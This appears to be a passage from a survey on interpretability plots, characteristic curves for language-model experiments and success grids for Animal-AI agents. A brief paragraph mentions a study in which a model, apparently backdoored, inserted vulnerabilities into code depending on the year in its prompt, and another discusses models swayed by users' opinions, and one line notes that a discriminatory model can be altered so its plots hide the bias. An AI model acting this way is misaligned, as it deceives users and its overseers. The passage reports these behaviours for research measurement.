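| 1 | 4 | **5** | 16 | 8.33 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | **9** | 8.00 |

The partial dependence plot slopes downwards, as though tenants paid less for a larger flat. The slope comes from the model's predictions for three flats that are not in the data, so no test of accuracy on the recorded flats could reveal this quirk in the model.

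The ALE plot has the same problem. ALE is meant to avoid it by making only small changes to real cases, but a change of one bedroom is too large here. In the interval from 0 to 1 bedrooms, the model outputs 5 for the real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, and 12 when that flat is changed to a studio with two bathrooms. The local effect is therefore −7, and it is −7 in the next interval too. The ALE curve falls far more steeply than the PDP.

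Intervals narrower than 0.5 would keep the altered flats clear of the quirk and recover the correct slope of 3. That is possible for a feature such as floor area, but not for bedrooms, which come in whole numbers. Narrow intervals also need more data, since the local effect can't be calculated for an interval without any cases. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* warns that too many intervals make the curve shaky, while too few can hide some of the model's real behaviour.

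### Why models behave oddly where there are no data

Ordinary training can produce something similar to a deliberate quirk. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that PDPs, ICE curves and related methods force a model to extrapolate. If two features usually rise together, the training data contain few or no cases that combine a high value of one with a low value of the other. The model's output for such a combination depends on how that type of model fills gaps in the data, yet the plots give these outputs considerable weight. For example, if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, these methods evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

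Hooker and Mentch tested this with data in which the output was *x*₁ plus a little noise, and a second feature, *x*₂, had a correlation of 0.9 with *x*₁ but no effect on the output. They trained 100 random forests on 200 cases each. Near the data, the forests' average output depended on *x*₁ alone, but in the empty corners it also depended on *x*₂. A tree has no training cases in the corner where *x*₁ is high and *x*₂ is low, so its output there comes from either the cases where both are high or those where both are low. The average over many trees falls between the two.

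Neural networks trained on the same kind of data had a different fault. Their predictions disagreed more the farther they were from the data, so the plot depended on which network the analyst used. Apley found the same problem in a simulation that retrained a neural network 50 times on two nearly equal features. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful.

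The problem arises when a flexible model is used with correlated features, which is very common. Correlation alone does not cause it. Hooker and Mentch proved that the slope of a linear model's PDP equals the feature's coefficient, however strongly the features are correlated. This is because a linear model continues along the same straight line where there are no data.

Correlation between features does not always distort the plots of a flexible model. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* reports that partial dependence plots (PDPs) and ALE plots often looked much alike in practice. It suggests using the PDP, which is easier to interpret, when the two agree, and recommends the ALE plot when they differ and the features are correlated.

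Hooker and Mentch consider several other remedies:

- The analyst can draw each ICE curve as a solid line only where the plotted value is plausible for that case. This requires an estimate of which values are plausible, and averaging only the solid parts would attribute the effects of other features to the plotted one, much as a marginal plot does.
- The analyst can look for the sum of simpler functions that comes closest to the model where there are data. This requires an estimate of how the data are distributed, which is likely to be inaccurate when there are many features.
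- The analyst can train an additive model to imitate the original and plot its shape functions. These plots don't require extrapolation, but they describe the imitation, which can't reproduce the original's interactions.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, include ALE plots among the methods that extrapolate, although the altered cases in ALE stay close to real ones. To score feature importance, they propose generating new values that preserve the correlations between features. They prove that cases altered this way have the same distribution as the real ones if the features depend on each other as described by a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that real data may not fit.

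Whether an analyst should avoid the empty regions depends on the cases the model will be used on. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* describes a model that adds two correlated features, except in one corner with no data, where it always predicts 2. The PDPs have steep jumps, while the ALE plots are straight lines. The chapter treats the corner as usually irrelevant, but says an analyst who expects such cases in future should simulate the expected data and draw an ALE plot from them. In the rent example, a landlord who converts a studio to add a second bathroom would want to know about the extra £1,000.

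Kleinau and colleagues note that someone can also alter a discriminatory model so that its PDP hides the discrimination.

### Showing several features at once with real cases

FINCH, a tool by Kleinau and colleagues, explains a model's output for one chosen case. It avoids artificial inputs by drawing every curve from the model's outputs for recorded cases. It also lets the analyst examine more than two features at once, whereas a heat map can show only two.

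The running example for FINCH is a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The analyst starts with the average prediction over all the data at each hour and sees peaks at rush hour. If the chosen case is a winter weekend, the analyst might add the day of the week next. FINCH then draws a second curve from weekend cases only, and this curve has a single peak in the afternoon. Adding the season narrows the cases to winter weekends and gives a third curve. To limit clutter, the tool shows only the newest curve, the one before it and the original. It also shades the area that the latest feature changed.

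Few recorded cases will match the chosen one exactly on several features. FINCH therefore takes the most similar 5% of cases or the most similar 50, whichever is more, along with any that are almost identical. If the chosen case is unusual, some of those 50 may not resemble it much, so the tool also shows how the selected cases are distributed.

A curve built only from real cases shares the marginal plot's weakness of mixing a feature's effect with the effects of correlated features. Kleinau and colleagues find that their curve for passenger class on the Titanic differs in shape from a PDP. They suggest that first-class passengers were probably privileged in other ways that improved their chances of survival, and that the curve takes this into account. The curve is therefore better for predicting how the model treats typical first-class passengers than for finding out how much the model relies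 on class itself.

Five people with experience in machine learning tried FINCH, one of whom had also helped to define its requirements. They gave it an average score of 82 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored out of 100. All five quickly understood the curves for a single added feature, but some needed help when there were more. All of them struggled with an optional view that separates a feature's own effect from its interaction with the others, and only three eventually felt they understood it. They answered questions about a diabetes data set and rated the explanations, but the study didn't measure whether FINCH helped them predict the model's output for new cases.

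### How much of a model a plot accounts for

If an analyst can't show every feature, it would help to know how much is missing. Szepannek (2019), in *How Much Can We See?*, measures this by treating the PDP as a set of predictions of the model's own outputs:

Υ = 1 − Σ [*f*(*x*ᵢ) − PDP(*x*ᵢ)]² / Σ [*f*(*x*ᵢ) − average output]².

A value of 1 means the PDP's height equals the model's output in every case, and a value of 0 means the PDP is no better than always predicting the average output.

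For the original rent model, the PDP for bedrooms gives 2, 5 and 8, while the outputs are 1, 5 and 9, so Υ is 1 − 2/32, or 0.94. For the rule 2*ab*, Υ is 0 because the PDP is flat at the average output. Adding the quirk to the rent model lowers Υ to −1.2, so the PDP predicts the model's outputs much worse than their average does. A low Υ can therefore be a sign of unrealistic inputs as well as of cancellation.

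Szepannek applied it to a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston from 15 features. Among single-feature PDPs, the one for the percentage of residents with lower social status scored highest, at 0.51, followed by the one for the number of rooms, at 0.41. None of the other 13 scored above 0.09. A two-feature PDP for status and rooms reached 0.76. A PDP needed six features to pass 0.93, which is too many to draw. An analyst could show several smaller plots instead, but Szepannek found no research on how well people combine more than two PDPs, and doesn't know what score should count as enough.

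A curve with a high score can also have errors that matter. Plotting the first self-driving car's success against visibility alone gives an Υ of 0.82 when all four conditions are equally common. The curve is correct in clear weather. In fog it gives a success rate of 25%, which is 25 percentage points too low on straight roads and 25 too high on winding ones.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

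Even a plot that fully accounts for a model describes only that model. *Performance is not enough* (Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a "Rashomon quartet", named after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. The quartet consists of a linear model, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network, all trained on the same 1,000 artificial cases. On separate test data, all four explained 72.9% of the variation in the outcome and had the same average size of error.

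Their PDPs nevertheless disagree. The data contain three features, each pair correlated at 0.9, and the true rule is a sine curve that depends on *x*₁ and *x*₂ but not *x*₃.

| Model | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Strong, straight line | Less than a third as strong as *x*₁ | Slight decrease |
| Decision tree | Strong, level at both ends | No effect | No effect |
| Random forest | Strong increase | Increase, about half as strong as *x*₁ | Increase, about half as strong as *x*₁ |
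| Neural network | Strong increase | About as strong as *x*₁ | Changes direction |

The features are so similar that a model can use one in place of another and lose hardly any accuracy. The tree splits on *x*₁ so often that it never uses *x*₂. The forest chooses from a random selection of features as it builds each tree, so it often uses *x*₃ in place of *x*₁. Biecek and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of each curve by resampling and found little overlap between the models, so noise is unlikely to explain the differences between the curves.

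Biecek and colleagues designed the data and adjusted the models' settings and random seeds to make the accuracy scores match. The quartet therefore proves that such disagreement is possible, but it doesn't show how common it is. To learn about the data, an analyst can train several kinds of model and compare their curves, though this takes extra training. If the curves differ, the analyst knows not to trust any one of them as a description of the data, but even if they agree, the models may share a mistake. Biecek and colleagues also suggest using marginal or ALE plots to look more closely at the correlated features.

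### Effects on the model and effects in the world

People often want to know what would happen if they changed something, such as the air quality in a town. A PDP can answer that question under some conditions. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that Friedman's formula for the PDP is the same as the back-door adjustment, a formula that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for estimating causal effects without an experiment. It gives the average outcome if someone set feature *a* to *v*:

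E[*Y* | do(*a* = *v*)] = the average over all cases of E[*Y* | *a* = *v*, *b*ᵢ].

Here *Y* is the real outcome, "do" means that someone intervenes to set the value, and *b*ᵢ stands for the other features of case *i*. A PDP replaces the expected outcome on the right with the model's output. The two are equal if the model has learned the real relationship and the other features meet Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires that none of them is an effect of *a* and that together they account for every common cause of *a* and the outcome. *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables…"* (Zhao, 2024) adds that the data must contain suitable combinations of features, a condition closely related to the problem of extrapolation.

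Zhao and Hastie apply this to air pollution and house prices in Boston. They assume that pollution doesn't cause any of the other recorded features, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that those features cover every common cause. In the PDPs of three models, pollution seems to have little effect on prices until it passes a fairly high level, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie say the drop could still come from a common cause missing from the data. In the same data, prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres, but the ICE curves fall, mainly at short distances. If the assumptions hold, buyers pay more to be close to work, and other differences between the districts hide this in the raw data.

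To read a plot causally, an analyst has to know what causes what, which the plot can't show. Zhao and Hastie describe the assumptions in their own examples as subjective judgements. They recommend PDPs as a source of hypotheses and say that the plots should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

Without those assumptions, a plot can describe the model accurately and still be badly misleading about the world. Zhao and Hastie mention a model trained on pneumonia patients that predicted a lower risk of death for people with asthma. The hospital sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A PDP would correctly show that adding asthma to a patient's record lowers the model's estimate. A doctor who concluded from this that asthmatic patients needed less care would put them in danger.

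A feature's effect on a model's predictions can be measured with the other features held fixed, as in a PDP, or with them changing too, as they often do in the world. In data on cars from 1970 to 1982, Japanese cars had the best fuel economy, and American engines were on average more than twice as large as Japanese or European ones. When Zhao and Hastie changed only the country of origin in a random forest's inputs, keeping engine size and the other features fixed, the predicted difference in fuel economy was much smaller than the difference in the data. The smaller difference applies to cars that are otherwise alike, but someone choosing between typical cars needs the larger one.

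*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) classifies the effect shown in a PDP as a natural direct effect, meaning the effect of changing one feature while the others keep their original values. It proposes a total dependence plot, in which the other features change in response before the model computes its output. Drawing one requires an explicit causal model of how the features affect each other, and an error in the causal model will change the curve.

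## Experiments that change the conditions of a language model's task

In a typical controlled experiment on a language model, a program generates many tasks that are alike except for one or two conditions, such as the length of a text. The analyst runs the model on all of them and plots its success rate at each setting. The plot is a characteristic curve if one condition varies, or a characteristic grid, usually drawn as a heat map, if two do.

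Generating tasks lets researchers test every combination of conditions and vary one condition at a time, whereas old results sorted by condition have missing combinations and conditions that vary together. A program can often work out the correct answers to generated tasks, and new random tasks are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

A plotted success rate is more precise when it is measured from more runs. If the true success rate is *p*, a rate measured from *n* independent runs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a true rate of 50%, that is about 16 percentage points with 10 runs, 10 points with 25 runs and 1 point with 2,500 runs.

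### Text length and position

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can use information wherever it appears in a long text. They gave each model a question and 10, 20 or 30 passages from Wikipedia, only one of which contained the answer. They moved that passage by reordering the set, and changed the length of the text by adding or removing other passages. Neither change affects the correct answer. Each setting used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google.

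Liu and colleagues drew a separate curve for each length, but their results also fit in a grid. The table shows the results for one of their models, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that could read about 16,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process).

| Passages | Answer in 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | 25th | 30th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 62.5% | | | | |
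| 20 | 75.7% | 57.3% | 54.1% | 55.4% | 63.1% | | |
| 30 | 73.4% | 55.1% | 50.5% | 50.9% | 51.8% | 54.9% | 63.7% |

The model did best when the answer was in the first passage, worse when it was in the middle, and somewhat better again when it was at the end of the longer sets. With no passages, it answered 56.0% of the questions correctly from what it had learned in training. Five of the seven results for 30 passages are below that, so with the answer in those positions, the passages lowered its accuracy. The average of the seven results is 57.2%, so reporting only the average would hide this loss.

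Length and position also interact. The model's success rate at the tenth passage drops from 62.5% in a set of 10, where that passage is last, to 54.1% in a set of 20, where it is near the middle.

The unhelpful passages were search results in order of relevance, so a model might have learned to favour the early ones. Liu and colleagues tested whether this explained the dip by shuffling the passages and telling the models that the order was random. The dip became slightly shallower but remained. It also remained when they replaced the search results with random passages, although every model's accuracy rose.

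"Lost in the Middle" also tested models on a task with almost no natural language, in which they had to look up a random identifier in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the matching pair appeared, while several other models again did worst when it was in the middle. LongChat-13B did poorly when the pair was at the start of the list because it tended to write code for retrieving the answer instead of giving the answer, which was scored as a failure.

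The shape of the curve varies between models. The smallest Llama-2 model did best when the relevant information was near the end of the text, while the two larger ones did well when it was at either end. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to texts of up to 128,000 tokens, placing the relevant information at six evenly spaced positions. Models generally did best when it was near the end, but in long texts they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start. The U-shaped curve therefore describes certain models and text lengths, and an analyst can't assume it for a new model.

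Later tests made the search itself harder. A model can often find an answer by looking for words from the question. NoLiMa, a test reviewed in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), prevents this by using questions that share no wording with the relevant passage. Of the 13 models tested, all of which accept at least 128,000 tokens, 11 were less than half as accurate at 32,000 tokens as on short texts. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

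Kutomanov also describes SEQUOR, a 2026 test of whether models keep following an instruction over a conversation of 50 turns. Compliance fell by more than 11% with one instruction and by more than 38% with several. A language model marked the replies, and it rejected 11.5% of the correct ones. If it made more mistakes in longer conversations, some of the decline would come from the marking, and the data can't rule this out.

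### Fitting success as a function of load

A grid becomes impractical when many conditions matter. Kutomanov instead fitted an equation to the results of 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Each request contained a meaningless stream of nouns and a list of rules such as "replace *lake* with *stone*". The model had to copy the text and apply every rule. The texts ranged from 20 to 10,240 words and the lists from 1 to 256 rules. This gave 642,430 replacements that a program could mark as right or wrong.

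The fitted equation adds up the effects of the conditions in log-odds:

log-odds of a correct replacement = 18.8 + effect of text length and word position + effect of density + effect of the number of rules + effect of the rule's place in the list + a random term for the request.

Density is the share of distinct words in the text that have a rule. For each condition, Kutomanov estimated a separate effect for each range of values, without assuming a shape for the curve, and then drew a smooth curve through the estimates. Doubling the number of rules lowered the log-odds by 0.43. Replacing every word rather than very few lowered them by about 9.

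Choosing the axes took several attempts because changing the number of different words in the text also changed other features of the task. In a text of fixed length, more different words mean less repetition, and with a fixed number of rules they mean a lower density. So although the model at first seemed to do better with more different words, variety itself may not have been the reason. With eight rules, the model got about half of the replacements right when the text had eight different words and nearly all of them right when it had 64, even though the text with 64 was longer.

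The effect of the text's length depended on position in the answer, so length and position needed a joint term. Doubling the length lowered the log-odds by 1.4 to 1.8 near the start of the answer but had almost no effect far into it.

In about a third of the requests, the model lost its place in the text or stopped before the end. These failures were more common in requests with more rules, but those requests also tended to have longer texts. Once Kutomanov accounted for length and density, the number of rules made no consistent difference. A plot of the failures against the number of rules alone would have made the number of rules look like the cause.

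Kutomanov summarises the fit as an instruction capacity of about 37 or 38 rules at 95% success, or 18 or 19 rules when every word needs replacing. The equation penalises each replacement only for its own rule's place in the list, whereas the capacity is the number of rules at which the penalties for all places in the list add up to the available margin. For the last of 37 rules, in a short text with few replacements, the equation gives log-odds of about 18.8 − 2.2 − 0.6 = 16, which means almost certain success. The capacity may be useful as an index for comparing models, but it isn't the point where the success curve falls to 95%, and Kutomanov has so far measured it for only one model.

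### Puzzle size and sudden failure

The best-known dispute about a characteristic curve concerns puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles that could be enlarged without changing the rules. They ran each model 25 times at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

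One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. In all four puzzles, success fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew larger. Ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, but worse on medium ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the reasoning models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems. Providing the solution algorithm in the prompt barely helped.

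Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the experiment's design. The clearest error was in River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve it. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases in a revised version, but pointed out that success had already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

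Lawsen also argued that models reached their token limit, or stopped because the answer was getting long. One model's output gave length as the reason for stopping. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for a 12-disc solution, so the limit can't explain failures at eight discs. Stopping early could explain some of those failures, but not a wrong move near the start. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255.

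Two other experiments tested whether the token limit explained the failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens and found that no answers were cut off, so it concluded that the limit was not the main cause of failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled with puzzles of about eight discs or more. They ran only 10 trials per size, enough to show a collapse but too few to locate it precisely.

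Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and most of the few attempts succeeded. This shows that the models could state the method, but not that they could carry out thousands of moves without a mistake, which the original curve measured.

The number of pairs was a poor choice of axis for River Crossing. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that held four. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that the hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat that held three, which leaves very few valid sequences of crossings.

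### How a constant error rate produces a cliff

The Tower of Hanoi curve can drop sharply even if the model's ability is the same at every size. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length. If every move has the same independent chance *q* of being right, and one mistake ruins the attempt, the chance of success is *q* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

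| Discs | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | almost 0% |

A model that makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 99.9% accuracy would solve 88% of puzzles with seven discs but only 2% of those with 12. The drop looks steep when success is plotted against the number of discs, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. If the logarithm of the success rate is plotted against the number of moves instead, a constant error rate gives a straight line. A line that bends downwards would mean that the model makes more errors per move in larger puzzles.

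Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine discs. A success rate of 18.2% over 255 moves corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that accuracy, the model would solve about 3% of nine-disc puzzles and have a 43% chance of failing 25 attempts in a row. A constant error rate per move could therefore explain the collapse.

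Shojaee and colleagues reject the related explanation that long answers fail because models choose each token partly at random. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, it still collapsed, at eight discs instead of nine. This is good evidence against random sampling as the cause, but it doesn't rule out an accumulation of mistakes, because a wrong move can also be the model's most likely choice.

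A better test varies the number of moves without changing the number of discs. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) does this by asking for only the first moves of a 10-disc puzzle, with the discs relabelled at random so that a memorised solution won't work. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a formula for accumulating small random errors. The paper concludes that the collapse is not a failure of reasoning.

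Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 discs, but before move 50 with 12. This doesn't fit a constant chance of a mistake on each move, which would put the first mistake at about the same point in both puzzles, on average. *LEAD* (2026) uses a format that could help to explain such differences. The model gives both its move and the resulting position of the discs, so an analyst can tell whether it chose the wrong move or tracked the discs incorrectly.

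The curves also depend on the system around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents MAKER, a system that uses language models to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. The puzzle takes more than a million moves, so a single model would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of doing the same.

### Plotting tendencies instead of success

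The same experiments can measure what a model tends to do, whether or not it succeeds. Shojaee and colleagues plotted how many tokens the reasoning models used for thinking. The number rose with puzzle size, then fell near the point where success collapsed, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. They took this decline as a sign of a limit on how the models scale their reasoning. The token counts are also consistent with Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' suggestion that a model may implicitly recognise that a puzzle is beyond it.

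When a model solves a puzzle a few moves at a time, total token use can also drop simply because an early mistake ends the attempt after fewer requests. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues therefore prefer the average number of tokens per request. This also fell for the largest puzzles when Gemini 2.5 Pro worked alone. When two copies of the model worked together, token use stayed high, and they often moved discs back and forth without finishing.

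The condition on the axis can be part of the prompt. In the experiment described earlier, Hubinger and colleagues varied the year given in the prompt and measured how often the model inserted vulnerabilities into code. To study whether a model agrees with its users too readily, an analyst could ask the same questions with the user stating a correct opinion, an incorrect opinion or none.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model is swayed by the user. Suppose users are right half the time. One model answers 90% of questions correctly when the user is right and 50% when the user is wrong, while another answers 70% correctly in both cases. Both models have an overall accuracy of 70%, but only the first is swayed by the user. An analyst would see this difference only by plotting the two conditions separately.

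### What an average over wordings hides

A model may succeed with one wording of a request and fail with another that means the same thing. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's accessibility as the share of its equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. A model's accessibility profile is the distribution of these shares over all the questions in a benchmark.

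Suppose one model is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest, while another has an even chance of being right on each wording of each question. Both average 50% accuracy. The table shows their results when someone picks a question at random and asks it in three independently chosen wordings.

| Result | Always right on half the questions | Right half the time on every question |
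|---|---|---|
| One wording, correct | 50% | 50% |
| All three correct | 50% | 12.5% |
| At least one correct | 50% | 87.5% |

The first model is better if an automated system will use every answer without checking it, and the second is better if the user can recognise a good answer and try again. An average over wordings can't distinguish the two models, just as a partial dependence plot can't show whether the individual curves it averages differ.

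Faghih and colleagues plot the profile as a curve. The horizontal axis is a required share of wordings, and the vertical axis is the share of questions on which the model succeeds on at least that share of wordings. In the example, the first model's curve is flat at 50%. The second model's curve stays at 100% up to a required share of half, then drops to zero. The area under each curve is the model's average success rate.

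One study tested more than 20 models on six benchmarks, using seven to ten wordings of a typical question. A language model wrote the alternatives, and two others checked that they kept the original meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks on about 97% of a sample. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the typical model answered 55% of the questions correctly in some wordings but not in others. On two mathematics benchmarks and one for using software tools, the figure was 20% to 24%.

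Of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, about half swapped order when the criterion changed from succeeding on at least one of five wordings to succeeding on all five. On the tool-use benchmark, GPT-5.4-Mini was 6.8 percentage points behind the small model Qwen-3 1.7B when one success was enough, and 9.6 points ahead when all five were required.

Some of this variation could come from randomness in the models' answers. To check, the team gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same one. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the disagreement rate was 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between repeated answers.

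The profiles can also show changes that cancel out in an average. When Faghih and colleagues switched on the thinking mode of six Qwen3 models, average accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 3 points. But 25% of questions became more accessible and 32% became less accessible, and the share of questions that the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. The measurements give equal weight to all the generated wordings, but real users will prefer some to others.

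### From controlled tasks to natural ones

Results from an artificial task may not apply even to a closely related natural one. In the random-identifier test, Liu and colleagues also put the request before the list as well as after it. With 300 pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate rose from 45.6% at its worst position to 100%. The same change made little difference when models answered questions from Wikipedia passages.

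Natural instructions also affect each other in ways that Kutomanov's replacement rules can't, because each rule applies to a different word. Kutomanov cites a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed a 79-character line limit 97% of the time when it was the only style rule for its code, but 2% of the time when there were five others. Some of that drop may have occurred because it is hard to satisfy all six rules in one program, but the data can't show how much.

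Marking becomes less reliable too. In another study that Kutomanov reviews, models had to follow 10 instructions at once. A program marked 21.3% of the answers as following all of them, while a language model acting as judge marked 65.7%. A curve based on the judge's marks would have been far too high at 10 instructions.

Liu and colleagues also tried a more natural version of their experiment, in which a search system chose the passages, so several of them might contain the answer, or none. Going from 20 passages to 50 improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by only about 1.5%, although the larger set contained the answer to more of the questions. This fits the controlled result that models make poor use of long texts. But the extra passages were also less relevant, and the experiment can't separate the effect of lower relevance from that of length or position.

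## Success maps of navigation agents built from competition results

Burnell and colleagues tested their method on existing results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which AI agents attempted tasks adapted from research on animals.

*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which agents had to collect food in a small simulated arena within a time limit. An agent receives images of the arena and can move forwards or backwards and turn left or right. It passes a task if its total reward exceeds a threshold. The organisers wrote 300 tasks with three variations each and kept them secret while the teams trained their agents, mostly by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error. The highest score was 75.6% on the introductory tasks but 9.5% on tasks that required using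 an object as a tool.

Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, in which the agent only had to reach a reward in an open arena. They chose these tasks because the agents did so badly on complex ones.

### Choosing features from theory

Burnell and colleagues chose the features before checking which ones were associated with success. In theory, a reward should be harder to reach if it is small, far away or behind the agent, so they called size, distance and front-or-behind position relevant features. The reward's side (left or right) and colour (green or yellow) should make no difference, so they called these irrelevant. They labelled the tasks by hand from the competition's records and reversed the size scale so that higher values meant smaller, harder rewards.

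The correlations with success mostly fitted the theory but were weak: −0.20 for distance, −0.19 for being behind the agent, −0.13 for smallness, −0.08 for colour and 0.02 for side. They were weak partly because the data pool agents that nearly always succeed with agents that nearly always fail. Burnell and colleagues kept distance, being behind the agent and smallness because there were theoretical reasons to expect these features to affect success.

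A feature with no overall effect can still matter for a particular agent. One agent, Sparklemotion, did much better with rewards on one side than on the other, although the paper's main text and appendix differ on which side. Another, y.yang, did well with rewards on either side.

### From a curve to a grid

To draw a characteristic curve, the analyst divides one feature's range into bins, calculates the share of tasks passed in each and joins the points. A characteristic grid bins two features at once. Each cell's colour shows the success rate, and its opacity and printed number show how many cases it contains. Burnell and colleagues used distance and size for their main grids because the two were almost uncorrelated.

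This invented grid shows the results of one agent on 30 tasks.

| | Near | Middle distance | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large reward | 100% (8 of 8) | 75% (6 of 8) | 50% (1 of 2) |
| Small reward | 75% (3 of 4) | 25% (2 of 8) | No cases |

In the grid, success on large rewards keeps falling with distance. A curve over distance alone would hide this, falling from 92% to 50% and then staying level, because both of the far rewards were large.

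The real grids showed patterns that were not visible in the agents' averages. y.yang's success fell gradually with distance when rewards were large, but had no clear relationship with distance when rewards were small. Ironbar, one of the best agents, succeeded almost everywhere on its grid.

Burnell and colleagues also suggest using the grids to plan harder tests. An agent that can't reach distant rewards will fail any memory test that hides a reward far away, however good its memory is. The evaluator can avoid this by placing the reward at a distance the agent can manage.

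### Capability and conformance

Burnell and colleagues reduce each plot to two scores. One is capability, which for a curve is the area underneath. If an agent always succeeds up to difficulty 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and always fails beyond that, the area is 5. An agent that succeeds half the time at every difficulty also has an area of 5, so capability alone doesn't show whether an agent has a clear limit or fails unpredictably.

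Conformance measures how steadily success falls as difficulty rises. It is the rank correlation between an agent's success curve and a sequence that always falls, so it is 1 if success drops at every step and −1 if it rises at every step. For all the agents together, conformance was 1.00 for front-or-behind position, 0.80 for size and 0.60 for distance.

The score depends only on the order of the success rates, so a curve that falls from 51% to 50% to 49% also gets 1.00. Scores also mean less for curves with few points. The curve for the reward's direction has only three points (in front, to the side and behind), and three unrelated success rates would be in perfectly falling order one time in six. Burnell and colleagues thought the distance curve came closest to the ideal shape, which starts near 100% and ends near zero, even though it had the lowest conformance of the three curves.

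An agent's capability is its average success rate across the grid cells that contain at least one case. In the invented grid, it is the average of 100%, 75%, 50%, 75% and 25%, or 65%. The agent's ordinary success rate is 20 out of 30, or 67%. The two scores were also close for the real agents, with a correlation of 0.96, so capability would rank them in nearly the same order. Burnell and colleagues expected this and say the scores would differ more if the mix of tasks changed.

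### Two agents compared

The paper's main example compares two agents that it describes as having similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, and worse as they became smaller or more distant. Sparklemotion's successes and failures were scattered across the grid. Burnell and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru might be the better agent to deploy, because its limits are predictable.

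The success rates of Juohmaru and Sparklemotion may not have been that similar. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives 54% for Juohmaru and 36% for Sparklemotion on 69 simple tasks from the same competition. On those tasks, Juohmaru was more successful as well as more predictable.

Juohmaru and a third agent, daydayup, are more closely matched. Daydayup passed 52% of the 69 tasks, but its success depended mainly on the size of the reward and much less on the distance.

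### Predicting results from the features

Burnell and colleagues tested whether the features help to predict success by using 75% of the results to predict the other 25%. They compared simple averages with C5.0, a program that builds decision trees. The table gives the share of wrong predictions and the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

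| Basis for the prediction | Wrong predictions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Success every time | 45.3% | 0.453 |
| Average of all agents | 48.0% | 0.248 |
| Each agent's own average | 33.6% | 0.176 |
| Decision tree with the agent's identity and the three relevant features | 20.6% | 0.154 |
| Decision tree with the agent's identity and all features | 19.7% | 0.148 |

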